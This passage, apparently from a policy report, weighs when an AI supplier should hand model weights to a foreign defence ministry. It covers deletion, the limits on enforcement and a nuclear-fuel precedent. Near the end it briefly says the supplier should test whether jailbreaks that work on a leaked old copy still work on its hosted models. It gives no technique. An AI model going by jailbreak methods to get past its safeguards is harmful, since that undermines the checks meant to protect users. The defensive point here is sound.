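| The model has a dangerous capability that no published model has | Refusal for now, or an older version that passes the tests |
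| The ministry insists on a readable copy but cannot say what it would do with one | Refusal of the copy, with the sealed system still on offer |
| The ministry rejects all outside review of its logs | Refusal, unless the supplier would accept any use the ministry chose |
| The ministry keeps the contractor, whose owner turns out to be Chinese | Refusal for that site |
| The work can move to an unclassified network and survive a few weeks' interruption | Hosted access |
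| The sites fail their security tests | Hosted access for unclassified work until they pass |
| The open-weight model does the sample tasks equally well | No transfer, because the ministry can download what it needs |

### If the partner declines to delete

The ministry may refuse to destroy its copy when the three years end. If it has an ordinary reason, such as an unfinished investigation, the supplier can offer a short extension. If the two sides cannot agree, the supplier stops renewing the permission. The ministry can then run the model for up to 120 days, or longer if it breaks the seal.

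The date of the last delivery limits the damage. The version delivered in month 32 was already three months old, so it is seven months old when the agreement ends. By the earlier estimate, anyone can then download an equally capable model. Four months later, when the last permission has run out, the sealed copy should be behind the best downloadable models. The supplier has still lost control of a commercial product, and the estimate could be wrong for a model with an unusually long lead. But timing the last delivery well protects the public better than a deletion clause, because it works even if the ministry doesn't delete its copy.

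If the ministry has a readable copy of the weights, it can run the model without the supplier's permission. The supplier can end the licence, keep the deposit, refuse new versions and start arbitration, but none of these steps prevents the ministry from using the model. The US government could restrict the ministry's supply of chips, but it may not want to punish an ally's armed forces over an old model.

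Nuclear fuel has raised a similar problem. The United States supplied uranium for India's Tarapur power station under a 1963 agreement, then stopped after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress tightened the export law. When the agreement expired in 1993, the two governments disagreed about whether the United States still had consent rights over the spent fuel. The fuel stayed in India, but inspectors could at least check that it was still there.

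Nobody could do the same for the ministry's weights. The supplier should tell Commerce that the copy is outside its control and assume that others may eventually get it. It should also check whether jailbreaks that work on the old copy still work on the models it hosts.
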